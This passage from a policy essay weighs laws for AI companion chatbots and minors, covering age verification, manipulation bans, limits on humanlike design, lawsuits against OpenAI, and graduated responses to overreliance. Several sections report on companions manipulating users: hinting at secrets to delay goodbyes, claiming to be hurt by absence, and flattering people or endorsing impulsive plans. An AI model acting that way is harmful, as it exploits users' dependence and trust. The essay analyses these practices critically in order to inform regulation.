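Companies can't apply these rules without knowing which users are children. Adam's Law requires them to establish every user's age or give everyone the child's version. New York's second law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), lets a company accept a user's word that he is a minor, but not that he is an adult. The company must offer at least one way to prove age that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and it must delete the information afterwards.

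Protecting children therefore also restricts some adults. If a widower in New York who had talked to the same companion for two years refused to prove his age to its maker, the company would have to give him the version for minors, which can't present itself as his friend or bring up what he told it last week.

Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, opposes age checks for all users. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, she argues that they force chatbot companies to collect more personal information. She prefers a "child flag" that parents would switch on once, when setting up a child's device, to tell apps and websites that the user is underage.

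The flag would intrude less on adults' privacy and wouldn't burden the widower at all, but it would protect only children whose parents switch it on. The most isolated teenagers may well have parents who don't, and a teenager can also borrow or buy an unflagged device. The two methods could work together, with the flag as the usual signal and stricter checks for products that offer romantic role-play.

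### Bans on manipulation

Rules against manipulation limit how companies can exploit users' dependence. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities that arise from age, disability or a particular social or economic situation.

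The Bennett School essay argues that the Act's prohibitions focus on workplaces and schools and ignore intimate relationships. This is true of the ban on emotion recognition, but the ban on manipulation has no such limit. That ban is hard to apply to companions because it requires significant harm. When a companion hinted at a secret as people said goodbye, they stayed about 80 seconds longer. This was manipulation, but 80 seconds would hardly count as significant harm. A regulator would have to show the tactic's effects over months, which researchers have not yet measured.

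Adam's Law avoids the problem by naming specific practices. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return often, or asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. They must do the same for excessive flattery and claims to a special understanding of the child. An inspector can test for some of these practices directly by saying goodbye to a companion a few hundred times and counting how often it tries to prolong the conversation, much as De Freitas and colleagues did.

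A company can get around a list by finding a tactic that isn't on it. These protections also end at 18, although the tactics worked on the participants in the farewell experiments, who were adults.

### Limits on humanlike design

New York's Article 48, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, restricts how humanlike a chatbot may be when the user is a minor. The chatbot may not suggest to such a user that it is human, is alive or feels human emotions, or that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user. It may not present its replies as personal opinions, flatter the user, or ask about feelings beyond what a direct answer requires. It may not use personal information that the user shared more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

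The trial of warm and cold chatbots gives this approach some support, because warmth increased attachment. But neither warmth nor memory of earlier chats made much difference to wellbeing, and all the participants were adults. The evidence therefore suggests that New York's law will make minors less attached to chatbots, but it is unknown whether this will make them happier or safer.

The wording is also very broad. Read literally, the law would stop a history app from playing Abraham Lincoln for a 15-year-old, and might stop a writing tutor from telling her it prefers her second draft. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, says the law leaves unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The state's attorney general can issue rules to clarify this.

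Two of the bans could make a chatbot worse at noticing that a user is in danger. Someone in distress may mention on Monday that they are sleeping badly and on Thursday that they gave away their dog. A careful chatbot would connect the two and ask how the user was feeling, but the law seems to forbid it from using Monday's remark or raising the subject unprompted. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one chat into later ones, appear to conflict with the ban on using earlier remarks. An exception for information used only to protect the user would solve this without letting a companion use what the user once confided to seem closer.

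Lawmakers have taken a simpler approach to chatbot toys, which is to ban them temporarily. California has imposed a four-year ban on making and selling chatbot toys for children under 16, according to Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws*. New York's legislature passed a five-year moratorium while a task force studies how the toys affect children's development, as MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reports. A temporary ban makes sense while few families own these toys, because few children would have to give up a companion they already love.

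Safety standards for home robots, such as the international standard ISO 13482 for personal care robots, deal mainly with physical hazards like collisions. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots, lists addiction to robots as a hazard, but manufacturers don't have to follow it.

### Liability and the lawsuits

Liability can apply to any of the three worries because it makes a company pay for harm regardless of the cause. SB 243 lets an injured person sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Under Adam's Law, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. New York's attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation of Article 48 and can ask a court to order the destruction of models trained on unlawfully obtained data.

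On October 14, 2026, without waiting for these laws, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits against OpenAI in their state courts. They allege that ChatGPT's agreeable design leads it to reinforce dangerous beliefs, give harmful medical advice and encourage users to hurt themselves or others. Geo News (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI had not responded to a request for comment and that the allegations had not been proven in court.

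The states argue that OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by exposing residents to health risks. To prove the first claim, a state generally needs to show that the company's statements were misleading, which is easier than showing that a chatbot caused a particular death. Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends to products, and Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected its use against an opioid manufacturer in 2021.

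The states want OpenAI to change how ChatGPT treats young users. They also seek penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young people who were harmed. In addition, they want to restrict OpenAI's development of models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models share human values. The last demand has little to do with companionship, and a state court would have to judge one of the hardest problems in AI research.

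Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, Calvert (2026) says the suit probably gives other plaintiffs a model to follow and shows lawmakers which "purported problems" they might prohibit. He thinks nobody can ignore the suit, whether Florida wins or loses. That influence also calls for caution, because a legislature that bases a statute on the complaint may be acting on claims that no court has tested.

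In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, Replika's maker, €5 million, two years after ordering it to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority found that Luka had lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had failed to check users' ages. These findings concern data protection, and the authority did not find that Replika had made anyone dependent.

Liability deters a company only if it expects to be able to pay. Character.AI, which Kentucky is suing, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Disney opened the bidding for a licence to Character.AI's technology at $20 million and is hiring much of Character.AI's staff. People with claims against a bankrupt company often recover only part of what it owes them, and its technology can stay in use under another name. Small companion makers therefore need checks before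 release at least as much as large ones. Yet until 2032, Adam's Law exempts companies with under $500 million in annual revenue from at least the duty to report their child safety audits. This exemption probably covers most dedicated companion apps.

### Endings, notice and graduated responses

Some protections against dependence have to come from a companion's design. One proposal is to give the relationship a natural ending. Knox and colleagues warn against simply programming companions to die, since children grieved when their neglected Tamagotchis died, and adults who have bonded with a companion might object fiercely. A gentler option is a story in which the companion leaves to live its own life, as some Tamagotchis did.

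Even a gentle ending would be cruel to someone who did not want to part, and it might not fool an adult who knew that the company had written the story. Such an ending seems best suited to companions with a limited purpose, such as helping someone settle in a new city, where both the user and the maker expect the relationship to end. For other companions, a maker could let users choose a routine of less frequent conversations and make sure that the companion never says it is hurt by their absence. Knox and colleagues cite reports of companions that do say this.

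When a company ends a user's relationship with a companion, advance notice matters more than the story used to explain the ending. Neither SB 243 nor New York's Article 48 requires a company to warn users before it withdraws or alters a companion. Article 48 may cause abrupt changes, because it takes effect nine weeks after Hochul signed it and makes no provision for minors who are already attached to a companion. A 16-year-old could find on New Year's Day that a character who called her its best friend now denies having any relationship with her. Replika's users described a similar change in 2023 as a lobotomy. Companies could tell minors in December what will change and why, and suggest people they can talk to about it.

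*Graduated responses* are meant for users who show repeated signs of overreliance. Nguyen and colleagues' proposal, to begin with mild measures and respond to recurring combinations of signs, might work like this:

1. After a few weeks of warning signs, the app shows the user a plain summary of how their use has changed.
2. If the signs continue, the companion stops inviting further conversation and takes more interest in the user's friends and plans.
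3. If the user is withdrawing from other people or can't cut down, the app offers to help them find human support.
4. An immediate danger to life triggers the crisis protocol at once, whatever the earlier signs.

Waiting for signs to recur makes warnings much more accurate. Suppose that 200 of an app's 10,000 users overrely on it, and that a weekly check flags 60% of them and 5% of everyone else. In one week it would flag 120 people correctly and 490 wrongly. If the app acts only when someone is flagged in at least three weeks out of four, the chance of action for a person with a weekly probability *p* of being flagged is

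4*p*³(1 − *p*) + *p*⁴.

The app would now respond to about 48% of people who overrely and 0.05% of everyone else, or about 95 people correctly and five wrongly. It would miss more than half of those who need help, which is tolerable for a gentle reminder but unacceptable in a suicide protocol. The calculation also assumes that errors in different weeks are independent, but a novelist who uses her companion to write lonely characters would trigger the check every week.

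China's rules on humanlike interaction services took effect on July 15, 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to assess users' growing dependence, intervene when users showed signs of addiction, and prompt them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A duty to assess dependence addresses the problem more directly than a notice that the companion is an AI. But it also requires companies to keep assessing users' emotional states, which is especially worrying where the government can demand the records.

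### Specific rules or a general duty of care

Critics of the new laws accept that some children have been harmed. Ambrose writes that recent suicides and violence show a clear need for effective regulation, and she supports rules on conversations about suicide, parental controls and more research. She objects to measures borrowed from social media, such as age checks for everyone, mandatory time limits and bans on chatbots for all minors. She also tells policymakers not to "scapegoat sycophancy". With nearly 100 state bills introduced, she fears a patchwork of rules that would burden companies without protecting children.

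She is right that nobody has shown that time limits or universal age checks make companions safer. Her warning about sycophancy is less convincing, since training on users' approval has already made a widely used assistant flatter people and encourage their impulsive plans. A ban on flattery may still be the wrong response, because New York's law doesn't define flattery. A company can measure how often its model endorses a false belief or a dangerous plan, and a law could require the company to publish the result.

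Companies have also tried to shape the rules. OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law, while the sponsor of New York's bill said that technology and business groups had strongly opposed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. McQue (2026) reports in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* that technology companies are trying to get some of their key products exempted. A narrow exemption for a customer service bot is harmless, but exempting general assistants because their makers market them for work would leave out the products most people use to confide in AI.

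Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors, test for such harm and publish the results. No federal law specifically requires these tests, and the group argues that companies can quietly abandon voluntary promises. It cites a finding that large AI companies had kept only half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

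A general duty would cover manipulative tactics that no legislature had thought to list. Its drawback is that companies may not know what counts as reasonable until a court tells them. American judges sometimes use a formula from a 1947 case, under which a company should take a precaution if

*B* < *P* × *L*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the amount by which it lowers the probability of harm, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose that better crisis tests cost $2 million a year and prevent one death among a million young users. US agencies value preventing a death at over $10 million when they assess safety rules, so the company should pay for the tests. For gradual isolation, however, nobody knows *P*, and a company could plausibly claim that it had no duty to act. A duty of care would thus be most useful against the failures that researchers can already reproduce in tests,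 and least useful against slow dependence.

JCOTS describes a choice between the risks of doing nothing and those of acting with "untested policy solutions". It still recommends legislation, partly because companies hold the information that researchers would need to settle the matter, and it wants legislators to review each law's effects once it is in force. New York's restrictions start in January 2027 and most of California's in July, so researchers could begin measuring the effects by comparing teenagers in the two states during the six months between. They would have to survey both groups before January, and the comparison would fail if companies applied New York's rules nationwide.
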